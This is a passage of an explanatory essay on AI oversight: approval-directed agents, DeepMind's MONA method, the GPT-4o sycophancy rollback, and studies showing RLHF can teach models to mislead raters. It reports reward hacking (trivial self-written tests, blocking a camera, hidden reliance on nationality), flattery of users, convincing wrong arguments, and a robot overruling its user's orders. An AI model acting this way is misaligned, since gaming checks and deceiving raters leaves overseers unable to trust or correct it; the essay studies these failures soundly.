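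"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also argues that an AI trained to match experts' answers might have reasoned about physics in terms of gods 1,000 years ago and in Newtonian terms 300 years ago. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. This challenges Christiano's hope that an overseer can keep up by thinking for longer, since a Newtonian who thought for another month would probably still be a Newtonian.

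However, a physicist can approve an experiment without being able to predict its result, as long as she can see that it is safe and would teach her something. An agent that proposes good experiments can therefore help her reach a theory she would have rejected at the start. The agent cannot act on the theory until she accepts it, so the limits of her judgment delay her but do not stop her. That delay may still be enough to make a company lose to a rival.

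Silver and Sutton's alternative is grounded rewards, which are signals from the agent's environment. A health assistant might learn from its user's resting heart rate, and an agent that designs materials might learn from their measured strength. People's reports also count if they come after the event. Someone who says a cake was tasty after eating it is providing a grounded reward, while someone who predicts from the recipe that it will be good is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton therefore object to human judgment only when it comes before the result.

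They accept that an agent pursuing one fixed measure would not do whatever its users wanted. They propose a neural network that chooses and combines measures to suit the user's goal. If a user wants to learn Spanish, for example, the network could reward the agent for her exam results. She would also report how satisfied she was, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly.

The student therefore approves the measure instead of judging each exercise, so the agent can use teaching methods that she would never have chosen. But she has to notice if the measure stops tracking what she wants. A tutor rewarded for exam results may teach exam technique instead of Spanish, and a student who is happy with her grade might not find out until she tries to have a conversation.

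Investors evidently take the argument seriously. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that the company raised around a billion dollars in its first funding round.

### An overseer without the concepts

Steven Byrnes's objection in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* is that the agent must judge plans while it is thinking, by consulting a learned imitation of its overseer. A person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, and a useful AI might have to consider billions or trillions. No human can inspect them all, and many would be unreadable because the AI would express them in its own internal terms. An overseer who waits for results can at least see that an incomprehensible plan worked, but the imitation is limited to what the overseer knows today, so it has trouble with the unfamiliar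 ideas in the nanotechnology plan.

One reader replied that the AI was not born with those ideas either. On this view, either the ideas are nonsense and the overseer should reject the plan, or the AI built them from simpler ideas that it could explain. Developers could then reward it for explanations that the imitated overseer understands. This seems right for many technical terms, but it may not work when the idea is a pattern learned from millions of examples. AlphaGo's evaluation that a stone belonged on the fifth line came from a vast number of games, and it may not be possible to explain it through a short chain of definitions.

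Byrnes still wants to save the approval idea, and he uses human pride as a model. Someone who admires an honest person may avoid lying because he imagines that person's disapproval, even when nobody would find out. A religious figure or a cartoon character can guide a string theorist in this way without being able to understand string theory. Approval would similarly govern the agent's conduct, such as its honesty, while something else judged its technical ideas. The overseer's judgment would then no longer limit the agent's technical work, but this would give up part of Christiano's original protection, because an honest agent can sincerely propose a dangerous design. Byrnes does not claim to have a plan for building such an agent.

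### Christiano on the cost of understanding

These objections matter for safety because they bear on competitiveness, which is whether a design performs about as well as less restricted ones at about the same cost. In an interview, Christiano called competitive pressure in some sense the only reason there is a problem. A developer who insisted on understanding everything its AI did could go slowly if nobody else were going fast. He guessed that without this pressure the problem might still be a third as large, because people would want the benefits of AI soon.

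In the same interview he described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that no person can follow. Its overseers can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has debated Christiano's proposals with him for years, expected agents that depend on people to have a significant weakness in at least one important area of competition. Christiano replied that he saw no reason for an approval-directed agent to be at a serious disadvantage to one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, though he agreed that an agent that only imitated people would be.

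That reply depends on a condition that Christiano stated in another exchange with Dai. If a model trained on past data can predict that an action will turn out well and the overseer cannot, the approval-directed design loses competitiveness, because the agent has no motive to use its better understanding on the overseer's behalf. To avoid this, the overseer must know everything the agent knows, and Christiano calls the problem of ensuring this "informed oversight". He therefore accepts the critics' point about an overseer who knows less than the agent, and disagrees with them mainly about whether developers can build an overseer who knows as much.

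He also saw that the overseer might improve but always lag behind the agent. By the time people and their AI helpers can understand one sophisticated action, the agent may be capable of others that are even harder to understand.

Dai also raised the overhead of oversight. An agent that has to model a resource-intensive overseer can test fewer candidate actions than a rival with a simple reward. Christiano thought the overhead manageable if the agent seldom consults the overseer during training. For instance, if judging an action takes ten times the resources of choosing one, and the overseer judges one action in a thousand, oversight adds 1% to the resources used. He regarded an overhead below 1% as very modest. But the calculation covers only the resources needed for judging, and an overseer who doesn't understand the accelerator is no help even if the overhead is low.

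An overseer who approves actions because of their results may end up approving ones that only fool her measurements. Dai gave the example of someone who tries various ways of protecting a network and keeps those after which an imperfect detector reports no attacks. One of them works by misleading the detector, so she uses it more and more. Christiano acknowledged that overseers often have to approve an action because similar ones have turned out well, and that an overseer who refused to would be less competitive. MONA, a more recent training method, gives up some performance to avoid this danger during training.

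Go makes the choice look easier than it is. AlphaGo could not win by tampering with the score, because it could only place a stone, pass or resign. An AI that runs a computer network can affect both the network and the instruments people use to check it.

### Inferring what the person wants

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a simpler version of the problem mathematically. A person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot can obey or do something else. She knows what she wants but makes mistakes in choosing. Each action $a$ has a list of features $\phi(a)$, and $\theta$ records how much she cares about each one. The value of an action and the chance that she orders it are

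$$R(a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(a), \qquad P(a) \propto e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero she nearly always orders the best action, and when it is very large she orders at random.

A robot that always obeys its overseer can do no better than her orders. Milli and colleagues compared it with a robot that uses all her past orders to estimate her preferences, $\theta$, and then takes the best action under that estimate. They proved that the ideal version of this robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and does better unless her orders are always optimal. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is right. The worse she is at choosing, the more it eventually outperforms the obedient robot, although it learns more slowly because it can learn less from each order.

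The robot makes better decisions than she does, even though it can learn her wishes only from her orders. A passenger might want quick journeys but often name the wrong road. Her mistakes are in different directions, so they tend to cancel out, and after enough trips the car can work out that she cares about time and choose better roads than she does.

The result depends on the robot knowing which features matter. Suppose the passenger also gets carsick on bends, and the car has no record of bends. Her orders to take the straight road look like errors, and the car confidently overrules them. In simulations, robots with missing features could do worse than obedient ones, but robots that considered irrelevant features still did better. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys and checks whether the orders make sense under its model, and say it should keep obeying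 if they don't.

This robot is not approval-directed, however. It would take an action that served the passenger's wishes even if she would reject the action after thinking it over, and the protection in Christiano's design comes from not taking such actions. The difficulty in the model is also the reverse of the difficulty in Move 37. Everyone knew that the goal was to win, but the professionals had trouble seeing which move would achieve that. In the model, the robot already knows the relevant features of each action but doesn't know what the person wants.

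### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

If people can learn new concepts from a program, the limit that their judgment places on an approval-directed AI can rise. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this in chess. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned from the rules alone by playing itself, and it plays far better than any human.

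The researchers looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes as it examines a position. Each candidate concept was a pattern in those numbers that was stronger, or in some cases weaker, along the sequences of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred than along the alternatives. The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it improved an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

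Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), thanks them by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, without any verbal explanation, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying its lines and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, though one went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

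In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further to tempt a black pawn forward, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This apparent waste of time weakened Black's king enough to justify a queen sacrifice several moves later. After seeing the full line, the grandmaster called the move clever. With help, an overseer could recognise the value of an idea they could not find themselves and might have rated below the natural move.

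The grandmasters' results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one of the later puzzles, AlphaZero advanced a pawn instead of recovering lost material. The grandmaster considered the move but rejected it because of a reply by Black's rook, whereas AlphaZero had calculated that the rook would be badly placed there. Schut and colleagues also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the later puzzles and then chose another. An approval-directed agent would not play these moves, since the overseer has seen them and prefers something else.

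The evidence is modest because the study had only four players and no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. But finding a move is harder than approving it, so the scores may understate how many of AlphaZero's ideas the players could have recognised. The filters also removed most of the candidate concepts. Many of those were probably familiar or useless, but the study does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans cannot learn.

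### Tasks without a final score

Go is close to the best case for outcome reward. The rules settle who has won, a computer can play a full game with little compute, and nobody is hurt when the program loses. An accelerator takes years to build, so an AI could not learn to design one by building and testing a million of them. When outcomes are this slow and expensive to obtain, an AI trained on them has few to learn from, so an approval-directed AI is at less of a disadvantage.

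Simulators narrow the difference, because an AI can test designs in software. Skills learned on tasks with quick, exact scores may also carry over to other tasks. An AI trained on physics problems with known answers might propose a good accelerator for reasons its overseers cannot follow. The overseers would then face Christiano's dilemma even though no one had trained the AI on accelerators. But people still have to decide whether the simulator is accurate and whether the skill has carried over.

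Silver and Sutton concede that the earlier game-playing agents did not move from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. They expect AI to do so now, by drawing on many real-world measures and the broad abilities of language models. Some of the measures they list, such as profit and exam results, are easy to collect but only loosely connected to what people want. People want a school to prepare its pupils for adult life, for instance, but how well it did so may not be clear for 20 years, and by then many other things will have affected them.

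Hassabis thinks a truly creative AI would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, whereas Move 37 was a new strategy within Go. Inventing such a game is even harder to evaluate, because no final score would show that the AI had succeeded. People would have to play the game for years to find out how deep it was, and an AI choosing among a thousand possible games would need some way to predict what they would think.

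## MONA: an agent trained only on steps its overseer approves

Keeping later results out of the training signal is one way to stop an overseer from rewarding whatever fools her measurements, as in Wei Dai's network example. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents a method that does this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because each action earns credit only for itself, but the overseer considers an action's later effects when she rates it. The method builds on Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents.

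MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would object to if they understood it. In a single-step hack, one bad action scores well, as when a chatbot flatters its user. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that earn the reward only in combination. For example, an employee might volunteer to check his department's expense claims, which his manager may well welcome, and then pad his own. Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks harder to detect, because early actions can undermine the checks on later ones or lead to situations that no human has experience of judging.

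### Where the agent's foresight comes from

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the actions that lead to the highest total reward over the whole task. MONA drops the later rewards and adds the overseer's approval:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary:}\quad \pi(s_i) &= \arg\max_{a}\ \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\Big)\\
\text{MONA:}\quad \pi(s_i) &= \arg\max_{a}\ \big( r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a)\big)
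\end{aligned}$$

In these formulas, $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $a$ is an action the agent can take, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The reward for the current step is $r(s_i,a)$. The sum adds the rewards for later steps up to the last one, $T$, where $a_j$ is the agent's action at step $j$. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways the task might go. In the MONA formula, $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

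An ordinary agent can learn to take an odd-looking early action, because training credits the action with the reward that comes later, even if no one understands the connection. A MONA agent gets credit for such an action only if the overseer predicts that it will lead to a good result. She can base her prediction on the agent's explanation, other AI models' opinions or thousands of hours of research, but not on what happened next. If she waited for the result and included it in $r^{A}$, she would restore the later rewards that MONA removed, and in the extreme case the two formulas would be equivalent.

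Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could raise its score by setting it directly. At step $i$, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate situation and the two rewards for the current step. To prove this, they draw a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the ones it affects. An incentive to control a quantity exists only if a path runs from the action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts towards the agent's score. Later rewards don't count towards a MONA agent's score for this action, so no such path runs through them.

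Under the theorem, the agent can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer into approving its current action, but it gains nothing from preparing now to mislead her later.

### Writing tests and then code

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the expected output, and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended mainly on how many of these tests it passed. The experiment imitates situations where people rely on an AI to help define what counts as success.

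Suppose correct tests earn 0.1 whether they are thorough or trivial. Code written for the thorough tests passes 80% of them and earns 0.8, while code written for the trivial tests passes them all and earns 1. Under ordinary training, the totals are 0.9 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 0.1 either way, so training doesn't favor easier tests.

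Both agents received the same feedback, and the only difference was whether the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was reward hacking heavily. When asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code called Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on tests that were not used in training. Both kinds of agent tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

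MONA didn't directly teach the agent to write thorough tests, since nobody rewarded test coverage. The original model probably tended to vary its tests, and MONA didn't train that tendency away. An overseer who never notices coverage would not get much more of it from this method.

A reader of *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about the work, asked in the comments whether the overseer model could do just as well by choosing the actions itself. One of the researchers replied that the MONA agents' true scores rose during training, so they ended up better than the model they started from. If the overseer is that same model, the agent has exceeded its overseer's own performance. However, the researchers had prompted the agent to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, because Gemini was already too good at such problems to improve much. Some of the gain was probably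 ability the model already had. Running the code also provided information that didn't depend on the overseer's opinion. The experiment fairly compares two training methods, but it is weak evidence that an agent can outperform its overseer.

### Loan decisions and a blocked camera

For the second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted the agent to ignore nationality. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that used only cash flow could average $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed. Ordinary training had therefore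 produced an agent that still used nationality, while MONA had not.

The third experiment used a toy 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every move. The researchers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. But an agent could score with both boxes if it first used one to block the camera's view. Heath (2026) reports results from the original data for agents controlled by neural networks in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. The ordinary agent hacked the game 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent did it as intended 99.9% of the time and never hacked.

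Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it learned to stop. This is useful evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, because an agent that had merely failed to discover camera blocking would have looked equally well behaved in the main experiment.

The researchers designed all three tasks to bring out reward hacking, so the results don't show how MONA performs on ordinary work. They also tried a series of auctions between two agents, expecting ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored such arrangements but never settled on one, so the auctions gave no useful comparison with MONA.

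### How good the approval has to be

In the main gridworld experiment, the researchers gave the agent an ideal overseer. They calculated how much reward a well-behaved agent would go on to earn from each position and used this forecast as the approval. They then added random errors to the forecasts. The agent did the task properly more often when the forecasts were more accurate. With noisy forecasts, it needed a longer optimization horizon, meaning that training also counted the real rewards from its next few moves. Even with large errors, the researchers found a horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the camera.

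This is only partly reassuring, because random errors are less dangerous than a consistent blind spot. The researchers also knew what hacking looked like in their grid and could see at which horizon it began. An overseer who cannot detect the hack would have to guess that horizon.

In the loan task, nationality affected the decisions again when approval was based on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with a trial run, in which a fixed model finished the task and the score for its decision became the approval for the agent's first step. The agent could no longer benefit from coordinating with its own later steps, but it learned to influence the fixed model instead.

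Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the most cautious version, the overseer asks whether an action would help her finish the task herself, which restricts the agent to plans she could carry out. She can instead predict how useful the action will be to the agent as it continues the task, and then she only has to be able to evaluate the plan. The researchers expect this will often be the right choice. She could also hand the prediction to a research team or to a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. The agent can then use plans that only her helpers understand, but they may leave out something she needs to know. In the coding task, for example, traders might see that trivial tests lead to high scores and bet on a high score without telling her why. The riskier options are to play out the rest of the task in a simulator or, riskiest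 of all, in the real world. Using real-world outcomes amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

A developer who cannot rate every step would have to train a model to predict the approval, and Heath tried a small version of this in the camera grid. Simple classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the lack of hacking is not much evidence that learned approval is safe.

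### Choosing the size of a step

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a function that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. The researchers slightly penalised long code, which removed the incentive to do this.

Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but safely too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in one step. If a whole task counts as one step, its final result becomes the immediate reward and MONA offers no protection. If each step is a single mouse click, the overseer has to forecast the value of a click. In the comments on the blog post, one of the researchers suggested that a step for a computer-using agent might contain around 100 such actions.

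The same researcher would let the overseer see the screen immediately after each step. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table and an inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu" instead of "Book". Once she sees the menu, she can approve going back and then clicking the right link. The agent wastes some time but still gets the table. Her approval then depends slightly on the outcome, but only on the part that appears immediately.

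The size of a step also affects how far the agent can exceed its overseer. Within a step, the agent can learn from the immediate reward to use methods the overseer would never have thought of, such as an unusual piece of code that passes every test. But it learns to plan across steps only from the overseer's forecasts of what will help.

In a version of the grid with four partly transparent boxes, the researchers varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera. The more it needed, the longer the optimization horizon could be before the agent began to hack. But designers of a real system wouldn't know how many actions the shortest hack takes, so they would have to set the horizon conservatively. A person might be unable to judge even a short step by a strongly superhuman agent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out DeepMind's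 wider safety plan, which treats AI well beyond human ability as a serious possibility and therefore uses AI to help with oversight.

### What the agent gives up

MONA allows superhuman performance. The agent can work faster and on a larger scale than any person, and it can explain a new strategy well enough for the overseer to approve it. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can do better than copying an expert. In the proof, the approval for an action equals the reward the expert would earn, on average, if she took over afterwards. The agent can always choose the expert's usual action, so its choice at each step is at least as good as hers. For instance, a chess player who habitually exchanges queens may recognise, when shown a quiet pawn move, that she would win more often from the resulting position. The agent plays the pawn move, and can make a similar improvement on every turn.

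The proof assumes that the expert forecasts her own prospects exactly, and it measures success by the reward, which may not be what people want. In this idealised case, the agent outperforms the expert by relying on her ability to evaluate, but the guarantee no longer holds where her evaluation is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues accept that Move 37 would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for a MONA agent to find, because the foresight behind it surprised human experts.

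They describe a trade-off between an agent's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions will do good. Suppose that an unfamiliar plan is good with probability $q$ and brings a gain $G$, and otherwise causes a loss $L$. Rejecting all such plans is better on average when

$$(1-q)L > qG$$

If 95% of the plans are good, rejecting them all is worthwhile only when a bad plan does more than 19 times as much harm as a good plan does good. A bad restaurant recommendation rarely does that much harm, but a bad change to the software that controls a power grid might. Estimating $q$ is difficult because nobody can tell the good plans from the bad ones by looking at them.

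A developer might also reject MONA for the wrong reason, namely that it usually earns less measured reward than ordinary training, which maximises that reward directly. In the coding task, a developer without the held-out tests would have concluded that the agent with the trivial tests was the better programmer.

MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacking but cannot guarantee that hacking never occurs. Each step towards a harmful result might seem best to the overseer at the time. An agent might also acquire goals of its own and act now in a way that commits it to pursuing them later, even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

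In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with MONA, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. That advice may already be out of date. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a tool but ignore its output, and others that game their evaluators over many steps, and it lists MONA as a possible remedy. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that training language models directly on a reward in simple gridworlds raised the visible score but did not improve a hidden measure of safety, and sometimes worsened it.

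Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, told 80,000 Hours in late 2025 that developers would probably train agents on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. That would limit how far ahead ordinary training rewards an agent for planning a hack, but the hack in the coding task needed only two steps.

It is still uncertain whether MONA is competitive on realistic work. Its core team moved on to other projects and invited others to test it on tasks not chosen for being prone to hacking. The researcher who discussed restaurant bookings expected a MONA agent to be useful for operating a computer, but took no position on whether it would match an agent trained on outcomes.

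## The GPT-4o flattery incident and the copying of raters' mistakes

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within a single reply, such as flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

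### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, which measure, for example, whether replies are correct, safe and popular with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The company had tested this change separately from others, such as better use of the chatbot's memory, and each had looked like an improvement. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

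The new version endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded with lines celebrating hunger.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

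Several checks before the release had missed the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, none of which measured sycophancy. The small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each new model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the staff's impression, and later called this the wrong decision.

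The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on much the same evidence. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and how much people used the chatbot. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the trial as well, and the flattery will look like an improvement.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more to users' long-term satisfaction. In its second account, published on 2 May, it said it would also test new models for sycophancy before launch, take its hands-on testers more seriously, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when users liked the model. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

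Some testers sensed the problem before the release, and the company could see it within days, so the AI had not exceeded what people can recognise. But a thumbs-up records one person's immediate reaction to one reply, and that person is the one being complimented. Christiano's hypothetical overseer, Hugh, would have hours to consider whether the compliment was good for the user. The quick withdrawal fits Christiano's prediction that people could fix such failures by trial and error. However, he expected a careless overseer to get careless work, whereas this model encouraged people to make bad decisions.

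### Errors that averaging does not remove

With 500 million users, one might expect individual mistakes to cancel out. They do if the mistakes are independent. Suppose that an honest reply to someone's business plan deserves 6 out of 10 and a more flattering reply deserves 5.5. Each rater scores both replies, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2. The average score from $N$ raters is then

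$$\bar{r} = q + b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i$$

where $q$ is the reply's true quality, $\varepsilon_i$ is the random error of rater $i$, and $b$ is an error that all the raters share. The random part of the average has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{N}$, so it shrinks from 2 with one rater to 0.2 with a hundred. The shared part, $b$, stays the same. The table compares raters who make only random errors with raters who also give the flattering reply an extra point because they enjoy it.

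| Raters | Honest reply wins, random errors only | Honest reply wins, with a shared liking for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 10 | 71% | 29% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

More raters make the right result more certain in the first case and the wrong result more certain in the second.

Raters may make the same mistakes because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose emotional strain leads them to prefer soothing replies. If strain affects 20% of comparisons and raises the chance of choosing the soothing reply by 15 percentage points in those comparisons, then however many people vote, that reply's expected share of the vote rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%.

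Shared conditions also make a large group of raters less informative than it looks. If raters work in groups of $n$ and the correlation between judgments within a group is $\rho$, then $N$ raters are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 counts as about 48. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers as illustrations. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who rate language models, and the effect of strain on their ratings is still a hypothesis.

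Training can turn a small shared preference into a strong habit. To match a vote of 53%, a reward model has to score the soothing reply about 0.12 higher than its rival. If the language model was originally equally likely to give either reply, ideal training multiplies the odds of the soothing one by

$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. When $\lambda$ is 1, the model gives the soothing reply 53% of the time, just as the raters chose it. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, it does so 77% of the time. On a topic where raters preferred the soothing reply 60% of the time, the same training would raise its share to 98%. The raters' shared error therefore has the greatest effect where it is largest.

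In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result and tested it. They used questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, and for each they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. When they optimised against these reward models, by having a language model write several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one, the model agreed with users' wrong answers more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

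Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because a rater who shares the question's misconception will think a reply that agrees with it is correct. They have not tested this, but the thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT do come from the people who asked.

Some of the error also comes from the reward models themselves. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models that had preferred the right answer switched to a wrong one 12% to 87% of the time when a user suggested it. On mathematics questions, the rate was 60% for a small model and 25% for a larger one in the same series. The larger model was presumably better at telling which answer was right, so raters' liking for agreement is unlikely to explain the whole problem.

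The raters' bias may also be weaker than this account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human comparisons. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own questions, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. Often the preferred reply agreed with someone who was right, so choosing it was not a mistake.

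The differences between datasets were much larger for some kinds of question. When a user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment. Developers can therefore reduce the bias by changing whom they ask and how. But even a small average preference can have a large effect, since training can amplify it. Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points without further training. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of its users make sycophancy worse in some cases.

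### Higher approval without better answers

It is hard to say how much worse GPT-4o's replies became, because flattery can't be checked against known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on tasks with known answers. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

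Wen and colleagues trained the models on three rewards meant to imitate human judgment. For the reading task, one reward model learned from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and another learned from Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This was meant to imitate people in a pilot study, who had written only two or three simple tests each when checking programs.

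New judges then evaluated the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong work that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
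| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' work was hardly more correct than before. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. They used all the time allowed for reading questions, spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, and tested those programs a little more, so laziness does not explain the result.

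After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The faulty programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. Nobody had set out to teach the models to mislead. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct work instead, the models improved at the tasks and judges missed their mistakes far less often, so the misleading output came from the choice of rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

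These were small models, and three minutes is very little time to check a long passage. People can do better, since the reading test's correct answers come from the judgments of several people who had no time limit. But the reward model in the first row also learned from people who were not in a hurry, and it did no better than the one trained on quick votes. Either those people had blind spots too or the reward model imitated them badly.

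### Siding with the grader

Training can give a model a habit of flattery even if the model is unaware of being rated. More capable models can work out that a grader exists and what it probably rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge affects what models do. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run, which was meant to increase ability and included no safety training.

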